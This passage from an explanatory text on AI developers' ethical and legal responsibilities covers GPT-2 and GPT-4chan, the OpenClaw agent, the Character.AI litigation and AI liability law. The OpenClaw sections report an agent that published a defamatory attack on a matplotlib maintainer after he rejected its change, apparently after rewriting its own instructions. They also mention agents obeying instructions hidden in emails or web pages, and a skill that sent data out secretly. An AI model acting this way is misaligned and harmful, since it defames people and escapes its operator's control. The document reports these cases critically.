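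The formula fits software imperfectly because it assumes independent judgments, while developers read the same posts and talk to one another. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would fall from 65% back to 10%. Conversation can also correct an optimist who has missed a danger. But a fashion for openness could lead all ten to the same mistake, and describing a danger in enough detail to settle an argument may spread it.

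The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good and that the result is the same whoever acts. A developer who wants attention or investors has an extra reason to publish, so the real p may be higher than honest error alone would make it. The result can also depend on who releases the tool, since one developer may ship safe defaults and answer bug reports while another uploads the code and abandons it. This gives a careful developer some reason to go first, although most developers will easily believe that they are the careful one.

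Withholding a tool can also be a mistake. If the tool would do more good than harm, it helps that a single optimist is enough to release it. The unilateralist's curse applies in reverse to anything that one person can block, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If every maintainer of a library must approve a security fix, one over-cautious maintainer can leave all its users exposed.

Another objection is that unilateral action has sometimes turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly and notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes like Ellsberg's may be easier to remember than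 failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him.

A vote among people able to release an AI tool leaves out developers who never built it because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as the people on whom others will use it. Including these outsiders could easily turn the result against release.

### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

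In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale. The decision divided researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai, presented the case for release because few people had defended it thoughtfully, without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. GPT-2 is now outdated, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model like it at about $20.

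Connor Leahy, then a student, built his own copy of GPT-2. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that training took about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips more powerful than OpenAI's machine. He put the code and instructions for building the dataset online, and planned to release the trained model too. He argued that convincing machine-written text was coming anyway, and that people should learn about it while it was still fairly harmless. But he announced the plan in advance, and in an *Addendum* on the model's quality he asked for arguments that might change his mind.

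After talking to people at OpenAI and to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he decided in June 2019 to keep the trained model private. He still didn't consider GPT-2 very dangerous, but he changed his mind about releasing the model because a lab might one day hold back one that was, and developers would need to be in the habit of respecting such decisions by then. Overriding OpenAI's caution the first time a lab tried it would make that habit less likely to form.

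Critics called this purely symbolic. Leahy's own tests had shown that his copy performed much worse than the original, so keeping it private protected hardly anyone. But a symbolic act can be worthwhile if the aim is to establish a norm. Some readers also suspected that flattering attention from eminent researchers had moved him more than their arguments. That may be partly true, but he had stated his reasons and waited for objections before doing something irreversible, which is a good procedure whatever else influenced him.

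The norm didn't take hold in 2019. That August, two master's students released a replica of GPT-2. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience with language models, so a great many other people could do the same. They also argued that such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released its full model in November.

Under this formula, one person's restraint has little effect. If one of the ten people never releases, the chance that somebody will falls only from 65% to 61%. If a norm halves everyone's probability of releasing, that chance falls to 40%. Leahy's decision could therefore matter mainly through its effect on other people, but the students weren't persuaded.

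Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, has since reconsidered OpenAI's original decision. In the essay that Willison quotes, he compares AI forecasts with financial bets, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. This weakens the case that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to publish. It is also a warning to anyone who wants a norm of restraint, because people will stop respecting the norm if its supporters invoke it years too early.

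### Yannic Kilcher's GPT-4chan

According to the biography *Connor Leahy*, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and published open models, and later worked to prevent human extinction from AI. He did not become an opponent of open models. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that in 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a forum on the website 4chan known for racism and other abuse. The dataset contained 134.5 million posts written over three and a half years, according to Mellor (2022) in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*.

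Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum without disclosing that a machine had written them, and he put the trained model online for anyone to download.

Kilcher can't blame other users for the posts, because he used the model to make them himself. Mellor's headline complains that he experimented on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Kilcher described the project as "a prank and light-hearted trolling". In his defense, /pol/'s readers had chosen to visit a forum full of such messages, but most of the people whom hateful posts target aren't the ones reading them. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes a petition against Kilcher that mentions the forum's links to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo a month earlier. Even if Kilcher meant no harm, calling the project a prank doesn't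 answer the charge that it was reckless.

Publishing the model is easier to defend. Researchers might use it to study or detect hate speech, and even the petition accepted that someone could reasonably train a model on toxic material. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a forum post about the case, points to a report that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other researchers would have good reason to check such an odd result. But they could have asked Kilcher for access, and a public download also let anyone generate as much abuse as they wanted. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

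EleutherAI has a much better defence than Kilcher. GPT-J was a general model with many ordinary uses, and its makers could foresee only that somebody would train it to do something unpleasant. Kilcher knew what his version would write because he had chosen the data for that purpose.

The forum post treats the episode as an example of the unilateralist's curse, but the comparison fits only partly. As in the model by Bostrom and colleagues, many people could have built GPT-4chan and one did. But the people in that model act on a sincere estimate of the common good, and someone playing a prank may not have made one.

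Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated the petition on 21 June 2022, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it, according to The Gradient. Dustin Tran of Google Brain opposed unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but thought that a letter condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He had a point about the imbalance, since Kilcher faced hundreds of colleagues without an employer to speak for him. But Kilcher also had no employer or review board they could have complained to, and public criticism is one of the few checks on someone who works alone.

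Insulting developers is a poor way to change their minds. One reader of Leahy's posts guessed that he would have released his model out of spite if the same arguments had reached him as insults. Leahy also asked for opinions before deciding whether to release it, so his critics could still talk him out of it.

### OpenClaw after its release

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger ran into problems after he released an open-source AI agent called Warelay in November 2025. He renamed it several times, once because Anthropic complained that the name was too close to its trademark, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

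OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects to a language model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI provides over the internet. When the user sends a request through a messaging app, OpenClaw passes it to the model along with stored notes and a description of the available tools. The model responds with an action, such as searching a mailbox. OpenClaw carries out the action, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the task is finished. Scheduled reminders also let it act without a new message.

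Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, often written by strangers. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and the agent can rewrite it. OpenClaw is useful largely because people give it access to their email, calendars and files, which is also why mistakes and break-ins can be so damaging.

By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 26 August, GitHub listed about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, which are separate copies that developers can modify. A star is a bookmark, so star counts measure interest better than use. United Nations University attributes OpenClaw's importance to its audience, because anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use it, while earlier tools for building agents required programming. As a result, many of Steinberger's users had no way to judge what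 they were installing.

Security problems appeared almost immediately. In late January, researchers at DepthFirst found a flaw that could let a malicious website take control of a user's installation, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Cisco's researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. Agents can also follow instructions hidden in an email or web page as if they came from the user. In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw's use on office computers at banks and state agencies.

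Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that by 30 April the project had received 1,309 security reports, published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. The maintainers decide which reports are invalid, so outsiders may want to treat 535 as a minimum. Still, many reported "flaws" in an agent are probably intended behavior, since an agent is meant to run commands on somebody's computer. Steinberger complained that fifteen reports a day overwhelm a process designed for a few each year. An unpaid author has to read every report to find the serious ones.

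### What an unpaid author owes

Steinberger and his colleagues were open about the danger. Steinberger wrote that nothing of this kind is "safe by default". A maintainer known as Shadow told users on the chat service Discord that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line, but some people who couldn't use one ran the project anyway.

One can reasonably argue that the author owes these people nothing more. He gave them the program and told them it was risky, and they chose to run it on their own machines. His licence offers the software "as is", although that may not always hold legally. The program's popularity also brought him harassment and uncontrolled attention that almost made him delete the project, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news item *OpenClaw之父：一夜爆红，差点毁了我* (roughly, "Father of OpenClaw: overnight fame nearly ruined me"). If volunteers had to provide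 everything that a software company does, many would stop publishing.

A warning transfers some responsibility, but only to people who can understand it, and only for risks to themselves. A programmer who reads the warning, gives the agent access to her files and loses them has little to complain about. But a retired teacher who follows an installation video may never see a warning on Discord, and might not understand it if she did. The agent's developer knows he has users like her. He can't supervise them all, but he can choose the default settings, which people who ignore warnings also tend to leave unchanged.

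The developer's minimum responsibility is therefore fairly modest. He should choose cautious defaults where he can, fix serious flaws while he remains in charge, and describe the dangers where users will see them, usually in the installer. If he no longer has time for this, he should announce it and look for a new maintainer. Deleting the project would not protect existing users, who would still have the program but get no more updates.

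Steinberger rightly points out that cautious defaults have drawbacks. He wrote that tighter security had taken features away from ordinary users who ran OpenClaw on a single machine and rarely faced the threats it was meant to stop. That is a good reason to reject some precautions, but a weaker reason to leave out a sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, if an experienced user could turn it off.

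Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with a faster installation and a friendlier interface, but The Register reported at the time that the sandbox was still off by default and that the program stored passwords unencrypted. Easier installation attracts the people Shadow had warned away, so it should have come with safer settings.

OpenClaw's developer has a greater responsibility to people who never installed it than to those who did. Someone who receives an agent's emails, or competes with it for a volunteer's attention, hasn't accepted a licence or read a warning, and the user can't accept the risk for them.

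### Handing over a project

On 14 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use next, which he said would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (*OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). Steinberger said he had always wanted the project to stay open source, and that OpenAI had promised to let him spend time on it (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*).

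An exhausted volunteer may help users more by handing a project over than by struggling on. His duty to maintain it, including reading bug reports, ends once the new maintainers have the power to publish fixes, enough time or money to do the work, and whatever he knows about unresolved dangers. He may still deserve blame for harm from flaws that he concealed or carelessly left behind.

Steinberger has kept much of his control. This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026) reassured listeners in March that he "retains directional control", and OpenClaw's later announcement of the foundation confirmed that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." He therefore remains responsible for those decisions. He is also better able to meet that responsibility now that he leads a team at OpenAI that works on improvements to both companies'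 products. The foundation has hired ten people, six of them engineers, so nobody can still excuse the project's defaults as the work of one unpaid man.

The foundation is a registered American nonprofit that presents itself as neutral ground for every lab. OpenAI is one of its major donors, employs its chief decision-maker and sells models that OpenClaw can use, so the foundation's neutrality will need monitoring. But its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and the Chinese technology company Tencent pays full-time maintainers who work partly on security.

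OpenClaw's security plan focuses on ClawHub, the project's site for sharing skills and other add-ons. Scanners check each uploaded version, users can see the evidence before installing it, and the site can block malicious downloads. People can still install add-ons from elsewhere, because the maintainers don't want to "pretend users do not own their own machines". This is a sensible compromise for malicious add-ons, although the maintainers acknowledge that scanners raise many false alarms. The plan offers little protection against an owner who gives an agent too much freedom.

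By November 2026, a year after the first release, the foundation was courting large companies, according to an interview with its chief architect, Vincent Koc, in The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). Companies will probably demand better isolation and records of what each agent has done. Home users would also benefit if the foundation made those features standard.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

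In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who had not installed OpenClaw himself, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

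The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to the agent's blog without reading his account. He could reply quickly because he already knew how such agents worked. Someone who didn't might have thought an obsessive human had written the post and feared for their own safety.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and apologised, The Decoder reported. The operator usually gave instructions of five to ten words, and often replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent mentioned another developer's comment.

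In his last post on the case, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an agent. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in, which supports the first explanation. The continuous activity shows that a machine was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction.

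The operator bears the most blame on any of these accounts. If they ordered the attack, they used the agent to defame someone. If they didn't, they still gave a program a public blog and told it not to ask before replying to strangers, so they could have expected it to publish something harmful eventually. They had thought about the risk to themselves and isolated the agent from their personal data, but they took much less care to protect other people.

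The operator's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. The operator told the agent to "act more professional" but kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. An operator can switch an agent off, a power no employer has over an employee, though a comment posted from the agent's account argued that operators have fewer ways to discipline agents than employers have to discipline employees. The account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

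Steinberger bears a smaller share of the responsibility. The default SOUL.md encouraged agents to "have opinions" and invited them to keep revising the file. Rathbun's version also called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. The operator didn't know when that last instruction had appeared, so the agent may have added it. Steinberger could have foreseen that some agents able to rewrite their own instructions and publish text would publish something damaging, though he couldn't have foreseen an attack on this particular maintainer.

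A commenter on Shambaugh's post pointed out the weakness in this design, that the only safeguards were sentences in the same file as the personality. OpenClaw could instead have required a human to approve public posts unless the operator turned that check off. An operator who wrote "dont ask me" might well have turned it off, but that would have made it much clearer that they had chosen to let the agent publish unsupervised. Less determined experimenters would have kept the check.

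A company's model presumably wrote the text, but it is hard to say which company's, because the operator switched between several models from different providers. No single provider could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it on their websites. It is reasonable to expect providers to make their models just as likely to refuse when used through an agent, and to investigate complaints. They can't do much about an open-weight model on somebody's own computer, where only the operator and the tool's author can add safeguards.

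404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that published angry blog posts after Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned it. Anyone who now releases a tool for building agents can expect some of them to respond to rejection this way, and will find it harder to claim they were surprised.

Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator and hold that person liable. Tool developers could do part of this without waiting for a law if they made each agent display a way to contact its owner by default. Some owners would have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a malicious one would delete the address. But a careless owner would probably leave it, and a maintainer in Shambaugh's position could then ask the owner that same day to take the post down.

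## What the law demands of small developers and their founders

Scott Shambaugh wanted the law to hold a person liable for an AI agent's actions, and to some extent it already does. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a US appeals court's ruling that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Which person is liable is often unclear, since the operator, the tool's author and the model's supplier may all have contributed. Companies complicate the question further, because they exist partly to shield their owners from claims.

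### When a person is liable as well as the company

Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. If the dental engineer's employer loses a lawsuit and goes bankrupt, the patient can't take the founders' houses. But this protects founders only as owners. In the United States and other common-law countries, company officers are also personally liable for wrongs they ordered or took part in, even if they acted only for the company's benefit. A chief executive isn't liable merely for holding the title.

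This rule matters more in small companies. The head of a large lab can often say truthfully that somebody else chose a default setting, but a founder with eleven employees probably chose it or was present when it was chosen. The engineer can also be liable for her own negligence, though her employer is more likely to be sued because it probably has insurance.

The tool author has no employer, so he would have to pay for a successful negligence claim himself. Forming a company before selling support or a paid version would shield him from the company's debts, but he could still face a claim that he had been careless, because he wrote the code himself.

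Under strict product liability, a business in many American states can be liable for selling a defective product even without the carelessness that negligence requires. Courts developed this rule for products like cars and water heaters, and they have disagreed about how far it covers software.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, let people talk to chatbots that imitated fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. By March 2023, investors valued the startup at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In August 2024, the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google,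 which rehired both founders.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google that October. She brought claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

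The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. The ruling did not decide what had happened, because a judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

She treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design. Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. A claim that rested only on what a chatbot said would have failed as a product claim, because ideas and words are not products. This distinction would help the dental patient, because she is complaining about a default that closed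 her conversation.

On negligence, the judge held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The tool author's best defence may be that he cannot control copies people have already downloaded, but that defence would be harder to use for the next release.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim because users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway was "not prepared" to treat those words as speech so early in the case. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, announced that the chatbots' output was not protected speech, but the order left that question open. A later court could still rule that the output is protected, which would give developers a strong defence.

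The judge's reasoning about Google is useful to anyone who supplies parts for other people's systems. In Florida, a supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it plays a substantial role in building the part into a finished product and this makes the product defective. Publishing technology that somebody else copies is not enough. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had first built the underlying model and provided computing services tailored to the startup's needs.

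The tool author had never heard of the clinic and did nothing like that for it. His default might still count as a defective part, but American courts generally apply strict liability only to people in the business of supplying products, and he gives his library away. He also hasn't legally "aided and abetted" the fraud ring that uses his bulk-message feature. According to the Florida order, aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and a generic service open to everyone doesn't normally qualify.

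### What the court left undecided about the founders

Shazeer and De Freitas also objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction didn't apply, but argued that the founders were the company's "alter egos", so the court's power over the company extended to them.

This argument is hard to prove. The claimant must show that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Garcia alleged that the founders had personally written much of the model and directed the staff. She also alleged that they had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left "a shell of a company" behind.

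Conway found that these allegations could conceivably support the theory. She refused to dismiss the founders but allowed them to seek dismissal again after 90 days, to give Garcia time to gather evidence on the point. Tech Justice Law Project said publicly that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction", but the judge had not decided that. Shazeer renewed his motion, and Garcia's lawyers opposed it on 8 September 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's Senate testimony (2025).

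The founders also argued that the negligence claims failed because Garcia hadn't alleged that they "participated in or directed" the careless conduct. Judge Conway answered only in a footnote. Any jurisdiction she had over the founders would depend on treating the company's acts as their own. If that alter-ego theory succeeded, Garcia might not need to prove what each founder had done, and if it failed, the founders would be dismissed from the case. Conway therefore did not yet need to decide whether they had taken part in any negligence.

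Garcia might have avoided this obstacle by suing in California, where both founders lived. A court there could have gone straight to the more useful question of which design decisions they made. Parents suing in Texas faced the same obstacle. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reports that the founders asked to be dismissed from that case, saying they had no ties to the state. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025) describes the parents' alter-ego argument, which is much like Garcia's.

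No court resolved these questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the company, both founders and Google agreed to settle with her, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The case sets no precedent on when a founder has to pay, though it shows that a founder can spend well over a year as a defendant.

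Kentucky's case may get further. The day after news of the settlement, the state sued the company and both founders under its own laws. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the company's conduct. Officers are ordinarily liable for wrongdoing they direct or participate in. Authority to control is a looser standard, and if courts accepted it as sufficient, nearly every founder would be liable for nearly everything a young company did.

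Kentucky also quotes Shazeer's interviews as evidence that he knew the dangers. He said in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. He could reply that knowing why Google was cautious is different from knowing that a chatbot would harm children.

Claims against founders are worth more when the company has run out of money. Bankruptcy usually suspends private lawsuits against the company, but it doesn't normally protect its founders. According to the filings that Jones lists, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the opening bid for most of the assets Disney didn't want was $10 million in cash plus taking on some liabilities.

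The bankruptcy has also exposed a penalty that few small developers plan for, which is an order to destroy their models. For a startup whose main asset is a model, such an order could be worse than a fine. A coalition of state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on it. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered firms to destroy models as well as data. These included a 2022 case against WW International and Kurbo over information from children under 13, and a case against the photo app Everalbum.

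### Clearview AI's directors

Regulators in Europe have also tried to reach individuals. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition based on photographs it collected from the internet. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million after finding that it had processed the data of people in the Netherlands without a legal basis, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

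The authority then said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said directors are already liable if they know their company is violating European data protection law, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports. This test is harder to meet than negligence because it requires knowledge, but directors can hardly claim ignorance after a regulator has publicly fined their company.

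Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable and denied that European data protection law applied to the company, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The authority had threatened directors with personal liability but does not appear to have announced any action against one since. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. As in Florida, the main difficulty is getting legal power over people who live elsewhere, so a founder based in the Netherlands would not have the same protection.

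### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles in the EU a question that divided American courts. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, including psychological harm, as Inside Privacy notes.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Since outsiders can rarely see inside an AI system, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also sometimes presume a defect, a causal link, or both, and leave the manufacturer to disprove it (Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* summarises these changes). It can do this, for example, when the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, or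 when the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

If the dental clinic were in the EU, the patient could claim against the software company even though its customer was the clinic. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a medical booking agent not to close a conversation about trouble swallowing. The company could not pay her less by blaming the receptionist, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when somebody else's oversight contributed to the harm. The engineer would not be personally liable under the directive, since her employer is the manufacturer.

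But the directive would not help patients who got later appointments because they wrote in halting English. It does not cover discrimination alone as damage, so they would have to rely on equality law. The directive therefore addresses safety but leaves most of ethics, in the narrow sense, to other rules.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the tool author's hobby library is exempt. If the engineer's company builds the library into a product, the company is liable to the patient for the library's defects as well as its own. The author would lose the exemption if he charged for the software, or if he supplied it in exchange for personal data and used the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Under the directive's preamble, supply by a nonprofit is in principle not commercial.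 This probably helps projects such as OpenClaw, though paid services around the software could make the supply commercial.

Small commercial suppliers get a narrower concession. Normally, a company that has compensated a victim can try to recover the money from whoever made the faulty component. If a very small or small firm made the software component, the two companies may agree in advance to waive that right. A startup supplying software has reason to ask for this clause, but it does not affect what the victim can claim.

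The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, but many seem likely to be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills by June 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many countries were making little progress.

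If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there normally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Until the country passes its law, its judges have to apply the old rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can. A small developer who sells across Europe may therefore face rules that differ between countries for a while, and should probably prepare for the stricter ones.

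### Disclaimers and safety promises

Open-source licences usually offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability. Such a clause can bind the person who accepted it, especially a business that lost money. It has no obvious force against the dental patient, who never saw the licence. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. In England a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, though this restriction doesn't cover a pure hobbyist. American rules vary by state, and many courts refuse to enforce a disclaimer against someone harmed by gross negligence.

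Children are a special problem for consumer apps because a minor can usually cancel a contract. Garcia used this rule to disown any agreement her son had made with Character.AI.

Warnings have a different legal effect from disclaimers. In Florida, someone who ignored a product's warning label generally can't win a failure-to-warn claim, because a better warning would have made no difference. A warning in the installer is therefore more useful to the author than a disclaimer in a licence file, and kinder to the user.

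Developers' claims about safety can also increase their legal risk. Kentucky accuses Character Technologies of misleading parents by claiming that its service was safe and suitable for minors, and of failing to disclose that chatbots could tell children they were real people. The state is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A state can bring such a case without proving that the product injured any particular child.

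Courts tend to dismiss vague claims such as "safety is our top priority" as sales talk, but specific claims are riskier. If a founder tells customers that a pharmacist checks every renewal and no pharmacist does, the founder has made a false statement of fact and personally taken part in the deception. Fraud rules also protect investors in private companies, so a founder who cites a made-up safety test in a pitch is at legal risk long before there is a product.

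As a result, a company that publishes a voluntary safety policy and neglects it may face more legal risk than one that published nothing. The sensible response is to promise only what the company already does. Some founders will instead decide to say nothing about safety, which leaves customers worse informed.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

Liability law applies to developers of any size, but the newer laws on catastrophic risk mostly exempt small ones. These laws set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and, in the United States, for the developer's revenue.

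California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The state has since adopted California's two tiers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

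The EU's AI Act has lower computing thresholds and no revenue threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is "general-purpose" if it can generate text, images or video and its training used more than about 10^23 operations. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

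| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Open-source exemption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the stricter duties | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the stricter duties | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 for general-purpose models, over 10^25 for systemic risk | None | From most documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Duties apply to new models since August 2025 |

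For a rough estimate, suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Training with 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and with 10^23, the lowest European threshold, about $140,000. A small startup could easily exceed the lowest European threshold, but only a developer with very large backers could reach the American one.

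The engineer is well below all of these thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York law. In the EU, she would become the provider of a modified model only if she retrained it heavily, which the guidelines suggest means using at least a third of the computation used to train the original. Her company must still make sure patients know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

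The tool author hasn't trained a model, so these thresholds don't affect him. If he released a model trained with more than 10^23 operations, published its weights and let people freely use, change and share them, the EU would excuse him from most of the documentation. He would still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

A founder who hopes to reach AGI through a new method may run small experiments for years without passing any American threshold. If the company then trains a very large model, it becomes a frontier developer. In New York it will have to publish a transparency report on the model, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. But with no revenue it won't count as large, however much money it has raised. New York's original spending test would have covered such a company. This gap is plausible, since Character.AI was worth a billion dollars without revenue, although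 nothing suggests that its models came near the computing threshold.

Even large developers face modest fines in New York. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Bad publicity probably deters a company with $500 million in revenue more than these fines do.

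The federal government could still displace the state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill in July 2025, and Congress has not passed one since. New York's new AI office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, according to Davis Polk.

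### Who can safely report a danger

Disclosure rules depend partly on insiders, since officials will rarely know that a report is false unless somebody tells them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and it doesn't cover contractors. An engineer on another team who came across the evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, as would anyone at a company below the threshold.

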